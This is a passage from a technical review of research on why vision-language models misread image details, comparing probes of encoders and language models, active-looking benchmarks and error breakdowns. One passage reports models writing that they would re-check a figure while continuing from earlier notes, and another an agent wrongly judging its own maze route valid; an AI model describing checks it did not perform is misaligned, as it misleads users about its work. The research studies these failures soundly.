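On most of these tasks, the full model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. The gap between the encoder and the full model was widest with DINOv2. Its features matched 81.9 per cent of the points in two views of a scene, while the model built on it got 17.0 per cent right. When the encoders were read directly, DINOv2 was the best on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it was the best on none. A multimodal model's weak score can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of its encoder, which matters for the earlier comparisons of CLIP and DINOv2.

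Fu and colleagues then looked for the cause. Patch vectors from the connector and from most layers of the language model still gave good answers, so the detail had not been lost. Adding a few trainable vectors to the prompt helped very little, so the wording of the question is unlikely to be the cause. They also separately fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Tuning the language model produced the largest improvement on most tasks.

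Tuning the language model also made the models less biased towards certain answer letters. In the task of matching points in two views, the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the correct one was 0.49 before tuning, where 0 means identical. It was 0.50 after tuning the encoder and 0.12 after tuning the language model.

In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) looked for usable detail within the language model. In each layer, every visual token has a key and a value. For each later token, the model compares that token with the keys to determine how much attention to give each visual token, and then combines the values accordingly. Since the image comes before the question in the input, its values don't depend on the question.

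The values often supported the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. This happened on 33.3 per cent of questions about matching art styles, 18.5 per cent about visual similarity and 7.5 per cent about matching parts of objects. The model was right and the values wrong on 2.5 to 6.7 per cent of questions. On art style, the published figures imply that the values alone would score about 81 per cent, while the model scored 53.8 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

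However, some detail was lost in LLaVA-OneVision, one of the models in the study. Training had changed its encoder, and the output after the connector did worse than the original encoder on all six of the study's tests of outlining and matching objects. The language model's layers more than made up for this on three of the tests, which fits Takishita and colleagues' finding that a language model can compensate for weak visual features.

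Both studies also give the readout help that the model doesn't get. In Fu and colleagues' matching tasks, the researchers select the patches that hold the dots and set up the readout to compare them. The model has to find the dots, work out from the question that it should compare them, do so, and turn the result into a letter. The gap between the readout and the model includes failures at any of these steps.

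### Text symbols and filled squares

*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) describes an experiment which suggests that models locate things much better when those things are characters. Levental made 15 grids of 15 by 15 cells, with between 11 and 42 per cent of the cells filled. One picture of each grid used a full stop for an empty cell and a hash sign for a filled one, and the other used white and black squares. Three models had to copy out every grid as text, without running code.

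The score, F1, combines precision P, the share of the cells marked as filled that really are filled, with recall R, the share of the filled cells that the model marked:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Model | F1 with text symbols | F1 with filled squares |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% |

The scores for squares are very low. About 27 per cent of all the cells are filled, so a program that marked 27 per cent of cells at random would also get an F1 of about 27 per cent. Claude marked too few cells, ChatGPT marked too many on the dense grids, and Gemini filled dense grids with repeated L-shapes unrelated to the picture.

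Levental concludes that the models behave as if they had a precise route for text and a vague one for everything else. Part of the gap has simpler explanations. In the text version, every empty cell contains a visible dot, so the model can copy the characters in order. In the other version, neighbouring black squares merge and white cells leave no mark, so the model has to judge distances. Gridlines should have made this easier, but they raised Claude's score only from 29.6 to 32.6 per cent.

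The study is also small, with one run per condition, and Levental reports the better of two runs for Gemini. It does not show that the positions of the squares reached the language model. Both pictures pass through the same encoder, but an encoder trained on a lot of text may represent characters more precisely than squares.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that detail goes unused because a model turns whatever it can name into a word and then works with the word instead of the picture. Models matched nameable shapes across two images much better than squiggles, although probes found enough information for both. Teaching a model arbitrary names for the squiggles closed much of the gap. A hash sign is nameable in this sense, unlike a black region of irregular shape.

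### When the expected answer wins

The other version of the view concerns questions that the model could answer from expectation alone. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of animals with an added leg, such as a three-legged bird or a five-legged mammal. The models counted the legs correctly 2.12 per cent of the time. Of the wrong answers, 94.14 per cent gave the usual number for the animal. The models also did poorly on altered logos, flags and chess pieces.

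Other studies have found similar errors. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered well-known visual illusions so that the right answer changed, and many models still gave the same answer as before. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find malformed handwritten Chinese characters. Models most often failed by reading a malformed character as the most similar real one, much as four leading models read "cirto" as "grito" in HumanSightBench.

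These results show that many wrong answers come from the prior, but not that the prior overrode visual evidence. A model might answer "four" because the encoder missed the fifth leg or blurred it into the fourth, leaving no evidence against the usual number. It would give the same answer if the visual tokens clearly contained five legs and the language model didn't use that information. The models were slightly worse at counting birds' legs than mammals' legs, and *Vision Language Models are Biased* suggests that this is because birds' legs are thinner and harder to detect. That would point to missing evidence, though the scores are too close to zero to settle the question.

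The remedies differ too. A sharper image or a better encoder would help if the model failed to encode a leg. If it encoded the leg but didn't use it, the language model has to change, which is the aim of preference training on altered images.

### Blurring what the question asks about

Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tried to show directly that models ignore evidence they have encoded. The method finds the object that a question mentions, blurs only that part of the image, and compares the model's predictions before and after. Let f be the model's probabilities for the next token, given an image and a question q. With x as the original image and x<sub>σ</sub> as the blurred one, the Visual Sensitivity Index is

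$$\text{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. Genpei Zhang counts a case as insensitive if the index is below 0.05. For example, if blurring a spoon lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.8, and the rest goes to "no", the index is

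$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.037$$

so the model counts as insensitive even though its confidence fell noticeably.

Across six open models and three benchmarks, between 40 and 97 per cent of cases were insensitive. Genpei Zhang then took 83 cases that were insensitive for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and trained a probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from clear ones. The probes were right 72 to 79 per cent of the time, but the models' top answers changed in only 2 to 11 per cent of the cases. Zhang concludes that the encoder registers the change but the signal does not reach the output.

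However, the probes had to detect blur, where guessing would be right half the time, whereas the models had to answer questions such as whether there was a spoon. A blurred spoon may still be recognizable, and then "yes" remains the right answer. On POPE, a test of whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5 per cent of the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive to blur, and on none of the fifth where it was most sensitive. Insensitivity was therefore associated with errors on POPE, but nearly nine in ten of the insensitive answers were right. On MMVP the relationship was reversed, with error rates of 15 per cent for the least sensitive fifth and 25 per cent for the most sensitive.

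The paper's headline measure, the probe's accuracy minus the share of changed answers, adds to the problem. The resulting gap is 0.66 to 0.71. But a probe that guesses at random has an accuracy of 0.5, so a model that never changed its answer would have a gap of 0.5 even if its encoder had encoded none of the detail.

The models do use the image. When Genpei Zhang blurred whole images for Qwen3-VL, only 6 per cent of cases were insensitive, compared with about 42 per cent when the blur covered just the relevant region. An object's surroundings may often be enough to answer the question. Different models also tended to be insensitive on the same cases, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. This could be because the models share blind spots or because some questions are easy to answer without a sharp view of the object.

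### What a successful probe proves

Much of the evidence for this view consists of cases where a probe or a similar readout can extract a detail that the model gets wrong in its answer. These cases don't establish that the model had the detail and failed to use it. The pixels of a photograph contain everything needed to name the bird in it, and a good classifier can name the bird from those pixels, but that doesn't mean the model has identified the bird. A probe is trained separately and reads from a place the researcher has chosen, so the probe may be doing some of the identification itself.

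Zhaoning Zhang (2026) tested this inference in *Seen but Unsaid*. The main test used two images with the same four shapes in different positions. A mark in the first image indicated one shape, and the model had to give the letter that labelled the same shape in the second.

*VLMs Need Words* had reported that, on a task of this kind, the smallest Qwen3-VL matched 29.0 per cent of the squiggles correctly, while a readout of its internal vectors matched 74.2 per cent. But that readout compared vectors at the known locations of the shapes, which the model has to find for itself. In Zhaoning Zhang's version, a readout that used the known locations was almost perfect even on the encoder's output, because the two copies are identical pixel for pixel.

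Zhaoning Zhang therefore also trained a probe only on the vector at the position from which the model produces its answer letter. For the smallest model, this probe scored 36 per cent and the model 31, so most of the apparent gap had come from help that the model never received. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe scored 64 per cent and the model 41, and correcting for the model's bias towards certain letters left a gap of 21 points. The gap was also about the same for squiggles as for shapes with names, which is evidence against nameability as the explanation.

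So the larger model had the right match available at the answer position more often than it answered correctly. To test whether its answers depended on that information, Zhaoning Zhang edited the vector along the directions the probe used, either removing the signal or making it two or four times as strong. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so although the probe had found a real signal, the model was not using it to answer.

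The result was different for photographs in which the model had to match parts of different objects, such as the same leg on two animals. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 43.8 per cent and the probe at the answer position scored 43.3, so the probe found no unused information there. A readout from the relevant regions of the two images scored 16 points higher than the probe. The visual tokens contained the detail, but the language model hadn't transferred it to the answer position.

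Zhaoning Zhang then trained 32 attention heads, the units through which tokens of the second image draw on the first. The training used 2,000 examples and adjusted about 0.02 per cent of the model's parameters. Accuracy on new pairs rose from 43.0 to 71.2 per cent with no change to the encoder, so the model could use the detail for this task after a small adjustment. Training the same number of random heads in the same layers raised accuracy to 67.7 per cent, only 3.5 points less than training the chosen heads.

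Experiments that change a model's answer without any training come closest to showing that it could have used the detail it had encoded. GPT-4V's improvement with AttrSeek is one example. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used the attention of a model's deeper layers to locate the evidence in an image, then masked the image to highlight those regions. This improved accuracy in models from four families. Liu, Kamath and colleagues found that some of the visual keys in the last ten layers of LLaVA-OneVision were nearly the same for every image. Blocking the text from attending to these keys raised the model's score on POPE from 78.1 to 81.2.

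Each of these interventions proves that the detail was encoded but unused only for the questions whose answers it corrects. With AttrSeek, GPT-4V was still wrong on nearly half of the species. For those, the detail may have been unused, missing from the visual tokens, or of no help because GPT-4V didn't know the species. *Encoded but Unused* and *See, Think, Use* try to sort individual errors by these causes.

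## The view that one look at the image is not enough

A person can find out which plug belongs to a lamp by following the cable with their eyes, and where they look next depends on what they have just seen. Some researchers think multimodal models misread details because they don't look at images this way. The encoder processes the image once, and the model then reasons in words, which cannot capture every position and shape that the answer may depend on.

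*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much a description of an image leaves out. Twenty dots scattered over a picture have 190 pairwise spatial relations (20 × 19 / 2). The description "about twenty dots, mostly near the top" omits nearly all of these relations, so a model that later needs one has to look at the picture again.

A model that encodes an image only once can still look at it again as it reasons. The visual tokens stay in the sequence, and each new token of the reasoning can attend to any of them. With a zoom tool, the model can also have a region encoded afresh, which may add detail that the first encoding lacked. Only tests can show whether models do go back to the image as they reason.

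### Comparing, jumping and tracing

Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, tested three kinds of looking that people use all the time:

- **Comparing two images.** The first image shows an object made of several geometric shapes. The second shows it again, perhaps rotated as a whole and with other shapes nearby. The model must decide whether any part has moved separately from the rest.
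- **Jumping from target to target.** Each coloured shape in a grid carries a label naming another shape, such as "red square". The model starts at a given shape, follows the labels for a set number of steps and reports the colour it lands on.
- **Following a contour.** The model traces a wire from a numbered port on a circuit board to the component at the other end.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did badly on these tests and barely beat guessing on two versions. The three models that Berman and Deng checked read a label in the grid correctly 20 times out of 20, so poor reading doesn't explain the trouble with labels. On the wire task, the best score was 27 per cent when all the wires had the same colour. Scores rose when every wire had its own colour, because a model can then match the colours at the two ends without tracing the wire.

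In *CAVE*, Guo, Leng and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the same three tasks. They used 1,350 questions, apparently the whole original set, so each score averages results from easier and harder versions.

| Task | Guessing | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | Qwen2.5-VL after CAVE training | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two images | 50.0% | 44.4% | 53.5% | 67.3% | 71.8% | 100% |
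| Jump from target to target | 12.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 72.0% | 68.4% | 100% |
| Follow a wire | 4.0% | 17.6% | 23.8% | 46.4% | 52.9% | 99.0% |

The raw scores make comparison look like GPT-5.2's best task, but half of those answers would be right by luck. If a model solves a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance g of success, its score is s = k + (1 − k)g, and so

$$k = \frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

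For GPT-5.2, k is 44 per cent for comparing, 64 per cent for jumping and 51 per cent for tracing. Berman and Deng put guessing on the wire task at 14.3 per cent, which would lower the tracing figure to 45 per cent. The best models of early 2026 could do some of this work, and comparison was among their weakest skills.

CAVE trains a model that can zoom in on an image several times before it answers. Each step earns a reward if it makes the right answer more probable, makes the key facts in the image more probable, or uses a crop of a suitable size. Rewarding only right answers raised the average score on the three tasks from 25.2 to 26.7 per cent, and adding the rewards for each step raised it to 31.3. Even then, the small model scored close to chance on two of the three tasks.

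### ActiveVision

Zhang, Tao and colleagues designed their benchmark, ActiveVision, so that no short description of an image would be enough to answer the question about it. Its 17 tasks fall into three groups. In the first, the model scans the whole image, for example to count separate patches of grassland in an aerial view. In the second, it follows a path, such as a rope that crosses itself, and lists the labelled points along the way. In the third, it compares details in different places, for example to count the pieces of fabric whose outline matches a template.

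A program generates the shapes and paths at random, so the right answer is known. An image generator then redraws the result to look like a photograph. Redrawing could change a count or break a path, but three people averaged 96.1 per cent on the finished images, taking about half a minute per question, so it can't have spoiled many answers.

The six models tested in July 2026 got almost every question wrong. GPT-5.5 came first, answering 9 of the 85 questions correctly (10.6 per cent), and Claude Fable 5 answered 3 correctly (3.5 per cent). With so few questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 19 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 1 to 10 per cent for Claude Fable 5, so the ranking is unreliable. The gap between the models' scores and the human score, however, is far too large to be due to chance. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than earlier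 OpenAI models on HumanSightBench and may well do better on this test too.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 only a little. With reasoning switched off, it answered two questions correctly, no more than it did without an image. At its highest setting, it answered seven more correctly, at nearly a hundred times the cost. Claude Fable 5 did not improve with extra reasoning effort.

These low scores fit the view that models fail to look again, but they would also fit a model that looks again and misreads what it finds. Zhang, Tao and colleagues provide some evidence on this from the way the models fail. In three of the path tasks, the model lists what it meets in order, and the shortest path has six steps. If a model got each step right 90 per cent of the time, it would finish a six-step path in

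$$0.9^6 = 0.53$$

or about half of attempts. None of the 270 attempts (15 questions in 18 runs) was completely right, and most went wrong within the first one or two steps. A model that loses its place as it goes along would produce longer correct beginnings. The trouble seems to start with picking out the right strand at all, which is a failure of the first look as much as of the later ones.

The counting errors are easier to explain as the result of incomplete scanning. All the models undercounted, and they missed a larger share of the items as the true number grew.

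### Letting models write their own vision code

If models can't scan or trace by attending to an image, they might get the same result by writing a program that does it. Zhang, Tao and colleagues put three models into coding agents, which could run vision code and inspect the images it produced:

| Model | All 85 questions, no tools | All 85 questions, with code | 25 path questions, no tools | 25 path questions, with code |
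|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 43 | 0 | 10 |

Code helped most with comparisons, where an agent can crop a template and measure how well it fits elsewhere. It didn't help GPT-5.5 at all with paths, and no agent solved any question about counting tangled loops.

One failure came from a drawing of a network, where the task was to count the enclosed areas. For a connected network with V junctions and E links, Euler's formula gives the number of enclosed areas as

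$$F = E - V + 1$$

The network had 68 junctions and 77 links, so the answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. GPT-5.5 correctly chose this formula, but its code used colour to separate the network from the cobblestones behind it, and the texture made it miscount. The code found 56 junctions and 67 links, so the agent answered 67 − 56 + 1 = 12.

The agents also failed to notice when their code was wrong. In a hedge maze, Claude's program treated a shaded hedge as a path and drew a route on the picture between two openings that do not connect. The agent inspected the drawing and judged that the route never crossed a hedge, though a person would have seen at once that it did.

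The GPT-5.5 agent made 34 tool calls per question on average, 18 of them on images, and the agents took 12 to 15 minutes per question. They had plenty of chances to look again, but at least in the maze, they couldn't see the error when they did. This counts against the view that models mainly lack a second look.

### How failures divide on questions people answer at a glance

The answers to ActiveVision's questions are all visible, whereas the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* are about things that an image or video only implies, such as whether a car would fit between two others, or what the hidden label on a beaker must be, given the labels beside it. The designers rejected any question that could be answered by enlarging the image sharply. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 25 models, at 53.6 per cent, while people scored 93.1 per cent.

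The benchmark's designers then sorted 8,573 failed answers from 24 models by cause:

| Kind of failure | Share | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading what is shown | 53% | Wrong object, person or role (20%); wrong facing direction (12%); wrong size or fit (12%) |
| Missing what is implied | 41% | Missed a decisive cue (21%); wrong motion or order of events (8%); wrong hidden quantity (7%) |
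| Reasoning badly | 5% | Wrong line of sight; wrong viewpoint; wrong consequence |

The boundary between the first two rows is debatable. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* counts a missed cue as a failure to infer, but often the cue is visible and the model didn't notice it. Moving those cases to the first row would change the split to 74 per cent misreading, 20 per cent missing what is implied and 5 per cent bad reasoning. The small share of reasoning errors partly reflects the choice of questions, since the designers excluded any that needed calculation or expert knowledge.

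A closer look does prevent some of these errors. Four combinations of model and agent software, tested on 388 of the 522 questions, made 944 errors when the model answered directly and 759 when it could inspect the material repeatedly. Missed cues fell from 154 to 110, and errors of size or fit from 137 to 105. Errors in which a model mistook objects that overlap in the picture for objects aligned in depth barely changed, from 102 to 101; looking at a flat picture again adds no information about depth.

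The models' accuracy was 16.5 to 20.5 points higher in Claude Code than when they answered directly, but they also produced more than 42,000 tokens of reasoning per question, compared with about 3,000. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of looking at the image more than once. Better evidence than the overall gain is that missed cues fell while depth errors stayed the same, because extra reasoning alone would not obviously have that effect.

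### When longer reasoning makes vision worse

Reasoning at length could even do harm if it draws a model away from the picture. In *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 1,450 questions about text in photographs from the TextVQA set. They asked each question with an instruction to answer directly, reason step by step, or concentrate on the relevant region. Direct answers were more accurate than reasoned ones, and guiding the model to the region improved accuracy.

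Peng and colleagues explain the loss by scattered attention. Let B be the set of visual tokens that cover the relevant text, V the set of all visual tokens, and a<sub>i</sub> the attention that token i receives. Their measure is the average attention inside the region divided by the average over the whole image:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} a_i}{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j \in V} a_j}$$

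If the text covers 12 of 576 visual tokens and receives 6 per cent of the model's attention to the image, each text token receives on average (0.06 / 12) / (1 / 576) = 2.9 times as much attention as the average visual token. Instructing the model to reason lowered this ratio, which was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

However, Peng and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. The ratio therefore shows that the instruction to reason changes where the model attends at the start. It doesn't show that attention drifts as the reasoning gets longer, which is how they describe the problem. The link with right answers also seems to conflict with *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, which found that models answering the same kind of question attended to the right place about as strongly when they were wrong. The two studies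 used different measures, so both results may hold.

Peng and colleagues also tried to fix the problem without training. They selected attention heads that attend strongly to the image and concentrate on a small part of it, used them to find the relevant region, and strengthened their attention to that region while the model wrote its answer. Cutting these heads off from the image lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on TextVQA from 86.9 to 40.5 per cent, while doing the same to random heads made no difference. But strengthening them had a modest effect. Across four models and three other benchmarks, accuracy rose in ten cases and fell in two, and only the largest gain, 7.3 points, exceeded 2.

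Evidence from the strongest models is mixed. In one ActiveVision test, the model had to name the parts that differed between two panels. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 named 27 per cent of the real differences and wrongly flagged 21 per cent of the identical parts, which is little better than guessing. At medium reasoning effort and above, it named no differences. More reasoning seems to have made it more cautious without improving its vision.

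On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at working out past events fell by 14 points when its reasoning effort rose from high to extra high. The 11 question types average fewer than 50 questions each, so the drop amounts to about seven questions. From medium to maximum effort, the model improved on ten types and stayed level on the other. Longer reasoning therefore does not generally harm accuracy, and any harm may be mostly limited to smaller or older models.

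Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether models return to the image when they write that they are doing so. Using 800 pairs of images, mostly from mathematics benchmarks, they let a model reason about one image, then replaced it with a similar one that had a different meaning. Models often wrote that they would check the figure again, but carried on from what they had already written. The accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL reasoning model fell from 88.8 to 34.1 per cent.

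When a user asked the model to look again, accuracy returned almost to its original level. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models can re-examine an image but don't control when they do it. The test is somewhat unfair, because pictures don't normally change halfway through a problem, so a model can usually rely on its earlier notes. Still, the test shows that a sentence such as "let me check the figure again" is poor evidence that the model checked anything.

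### Comparing two images in a single pass

Zhaoning Zhang, whose *Seen but Unsaid* tested whether Qwen3-VL uses the details that probes find, traced how the model compares two images. Zhang found that it can do much of the comparison in one pass, without writing any reasoning, even though the task seems to need attention to move back and forth.

In Qwen3-VL, the encoder processes each image separately, so the comparison has to happen in the language model. Tokens can attend only to earlier ones, and the first image's tokens come before the second's, so the second image's tokens must attend to the first's. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the 32 attention heads that Zhang trained carry out most of this attention between images.

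To test the role of these heads before any training, Zhang made them spread their attention evenly over the first image, keeping the total amount the same. Accuracy at matching exact copies of a shape fell from 41.2 to 24.0 per cent, about the level of guessing among four options. Accuracy at matching a point between two views of the same thing fell from 76.2 to 44.0 per cent. The same change to other heads lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points. The comparison evidently depends on these heads, and on where they attend as well as how much.

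Disrupting the heads made almost no difference to matching parts of different objects, because the untrained model hardly used them for this task. This was partly because every option in the second image, right or wrong, directed attention to the mark on the first. Training the heads made the model much more accurate on this task. It mainly affected the wrong options, which reduced the share of their attention going to the mark from 19.8 to 12.3 per cent, while the right option's share changed little. Training also raised accuracy at matching points between views of the same thing, a task the heads had not been trained for, from 78.2 to 93.4 per cent.

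The model received the same pixels throughout and answered in one pass, so on these questions it had needed to make better use of its first look rather than take a second. Training all the attention layers instead, with a similar number of adjustable parameters, gave an accuracy eight points higher. When Zhang copied only the 32 heads' attention from that version into the untrained model, the model recovered 35 to 51 per cent of the improvement, so training all the layers had partly produced the same solution.

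Even here, working in steps could have helped the untrained model. When the shapes had names, it could usually name the marked shape, and it always found a shape's letter when given its name. Doing these two steps in order should give the right answer about 82 per cent of the time, but the model scored 63 per cent when asked the combined question.

Zhang's questions also involve a single comparison among four marked options, whereas each step in tracing a rope depends on the one before. Tokens exchange information once per layer, so a model with a few dozen layers can complete only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to write out an intermediate result. Better attention heads might let the model pick out the right strand at the first crossing, where most of the ActiveVision attempts had already failed, but a long enough rope would still require it to return to the image.

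## Tests of whether the detail is missing or unused

The rival explanations differ mainly over how often a misread detail is missing from the visual tokens and how often it is present but the language model fails to use it.

Estimates of how many errors come from unused rather than missing detail vary widely. One method finds the evidence inside the model for 84 per cent of its errors. Another gives a model the same visual tokens a second time, which corrects at most 19 per cent of errors on strongly shrunken images. Much of the gap comes from the methods' different criteria for whether a detail is encoded.

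### Probing each stage of the model

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes on the output of the encoder, the connector and the language model. The models included InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6). Each probe was a linear classifier that received the average of all the vectors at its stage. They compared the probes with the model's written answer, chosen from a list of options. As a control, they trained probes for LLaVA-NeXT on shuffled labels, and these did no better than chance on the tasks below.

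| Task | Model | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Language model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breed | InstructBLIP (7B) | 93.6% | 92.6% | 28.5% | 12.0% |
| Dog breed | LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 90.4% | 87.2% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Count of 1 to 4 objects | InstructBLIP (7B) | 96.6% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Count of 1 to 4 objects | LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 94.4% | 95.7% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
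| Left, right, above or below | InstructBLIP (7B) | 50.4% | 57.0% | 27.7% | 26.8% |
| Left, right, above or below | LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 49.8% | 49.8% | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Left, right, above or below | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.5% | 49.0% | 72.6% | 74.0% |

Chandhok and colleagues attribute errors on fine categories and counting to the language model, because probes do well until the language model starts processing the image. They trace errors about spatial arrangement to the encoder, where probes are right only half the time.

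The result on fine categories agrees with that of Yu and colleagues, whose bird classifiers also did far better than the full model. But the probes learned from labelled photographs of the breeds in the test, whereas only 0.17 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds, so the language model may never have learned which features go with which name. That would be a fault on the language side, but it would come from a gap in training, not from ignoring detail the model knew how to use. InstructBLIP also had trouble turning its language model's output into a written answer. On bird species, a probe on that output was right 60.7 per cent of the time, while the written answers were right 13.0 per cent of the time.

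The conclusion about spatial arrangement is weaker. The larger LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.0 per cent of these questions correctly, although the probe on its encoder scored only 50.5 per cent. Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5's language model, scored 25.6 per cent without the image, which is chance, so LLaVA-1.5's additional correct answers must have relied on the encoder's output. The probe did not detect the spatial information there, probably because averaging the patch vectors discards most of the information about where each one came from. An image of a cat to the left of a dog gives nearly the same average as one with the cat on the right. Li, Koh and Du had likewise found that CLIP's patch vectors distinguished left from right when its summary vector barely did.

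### Reading a colour from a grey photograph

A probe can also make the opposite mistake and indicate a detail that is not in the picture. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, collected photographs of 708 kinds of object that have a typical colour, such as bananas. They turned the photographs grey, evened out the brightness, and trained linear probes on five encoders to predict each object's typical colour from ten options. They tested the probes on kinds of object not used in training. At the best layer of each encoder, the probes were right 40 to 44 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for always guessing the most common colour.

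Chen and colleagues checked whether brightness in the grey images revealed the original colour. They repeated the test with objects that had been recoloured before being turned grey, such as a blue strawberry. The probes could not recover the blue, but they could still recover a strawberry's usual red. They were therefore detecting the type of object and the colour associated with it.

If a model labels a yellow banana green but a probe on its encoder predicts "yellow", the encoder may have captured the colour and the language model may not have used it. The result is weak evidence for this without a control in which the colour is absent and everything else stays the same, because the probe might also predict "yellow" for a grey photograph of the same banana.

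The same experiments show that a linear probe can fail even when the information is present. In two multimodal models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, probes identified objects much less accurately from the trained encoder than from the original CLIP. Accuracy recovered at later stages of the models, and in mPLUG-Owl most of the recovery came at the connector. A connector cannot add information about the image, so the encoder's output must have contained that information in a form that a linear probe could not extract.

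### Estimating the share of errors with evidence encoded

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used a probe to estimate how often a model had encoded the evidence it needed when it answered wrongly, and tried to allow for the probe's own mistakes. They asked the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 crowded photographs. The models chose each answer from a list of options, such as 11 colours.

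Their probe, VELens, works inside the language model. A language model ends with an output head, a matrix that turns the last layer's vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. VELens applies this head to the visual tokens at every layer, which gives a ranking of words for each patch of the image. If the question is about a traffic light that is really red, VELens takes the patches inside the light's box, which human annotators have drawn, and calculates for each patch

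$$s = \frac{\text{number of rival colour words ranked below "red"}}{\text{number of rival colour words}}$$

If "red" outranks nine of ten rivals, s is 0.9. VELens averages s over the patches to get one score per layer, and a small classifier trained on annotated objects turns these scores into a yes or no. A second classifier tests whether the model has located the object. VELens counts the evidence as encoded only if both classifiers return yes. On objects with known attributes, the best combined probe scored 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

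The probe found the evidence for 84.4 per cent of the questions that LLaVA-1.6 got wrong and 70.0 per cent of those that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong.

Since the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors with the evidence encoded, and d the share in which the probe finds it. The probe finds nothing in a share 1 − d of the errors. These include at least some of the errors where the evidence is truly absent, which make up 1 − μ of the total. If the probe correctly finds nothing in a share r of those, then

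$$1 - d \ge r(1 - \mu), \quad \text{so} \quad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{1 - d}{r}$$

Nobody can measure r directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues therefore added noise to each object, enough to degrade it visibly but not enough to hide the right answer, and ran the probe again. They assume that the probe finds nothing in truly absent cases at least as often as it does in these noisy ones. The published figures imply that this happened in about 69 per cent of LLaVA-1.6's errors, which gives

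$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{0.156}{0.69} = 0.77$$

The exact lower bounds are 77.5 per cent for LLaVA-1.6 and 61.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL. Blurring everything except the object gives an upper bound, but the blur raised LLaVA-1.6's detection rate by only about two points, so that bound is close to 100 per cent and is not very informative.

The assumption may not hold, because noise hides the object as well as its colour. When a model fails to encode a colour, the object may still be recognizable, and the probe can then rely on the object's typical colour, as the probes on grey photographs did. In that case r would be lower than 0.69 and the bound would fall. For LLaVA-1.6, the bound would drop below half only if the probe reported evidence in more than 69 per cent of the cases that have none. For Qwen2.5-VL, 40 per cent would be enough, which is about the rate at which probes named the right colour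 from a grey photograph, though the two rates are not strictly comparable. Models also probably make more errors on objects with unusual colours, where relying on the typical colour would make the probe miss evidence instead of falsely reporting it. Running VELens on grey versions of the same photographs would settle this for colour by measuring r where the colour is known to be absent.

The labels are also a problem because Veikherman and colleagues merged the dataset's finer labels to shorten the lists of options, so "octagonal" counts as "triangular" and "off white" as "gray". A model that calls a stop sign round would be marked wrong. A probe trained on the same labels can learn that octagons count as triangles, and the error then counts as a case where the model had the visual detail but did not use it. The number of such errors is unknown.

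Their best evidence comes from an intervention that increased attention from the question's tokens to the object's region, about sevenfold before rescaling. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where the probe had found the evidence and 12 per cent of the other errors, but it also spoiled nearly 5 per cent of answers that had been right. The correction rate was about twice as high where the probe had found the evidence, so the probe was evidently tracking something that matters. But three quarters of those errors remained, even though the intervention used a box showing where to look.

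### Four ways to take a second look

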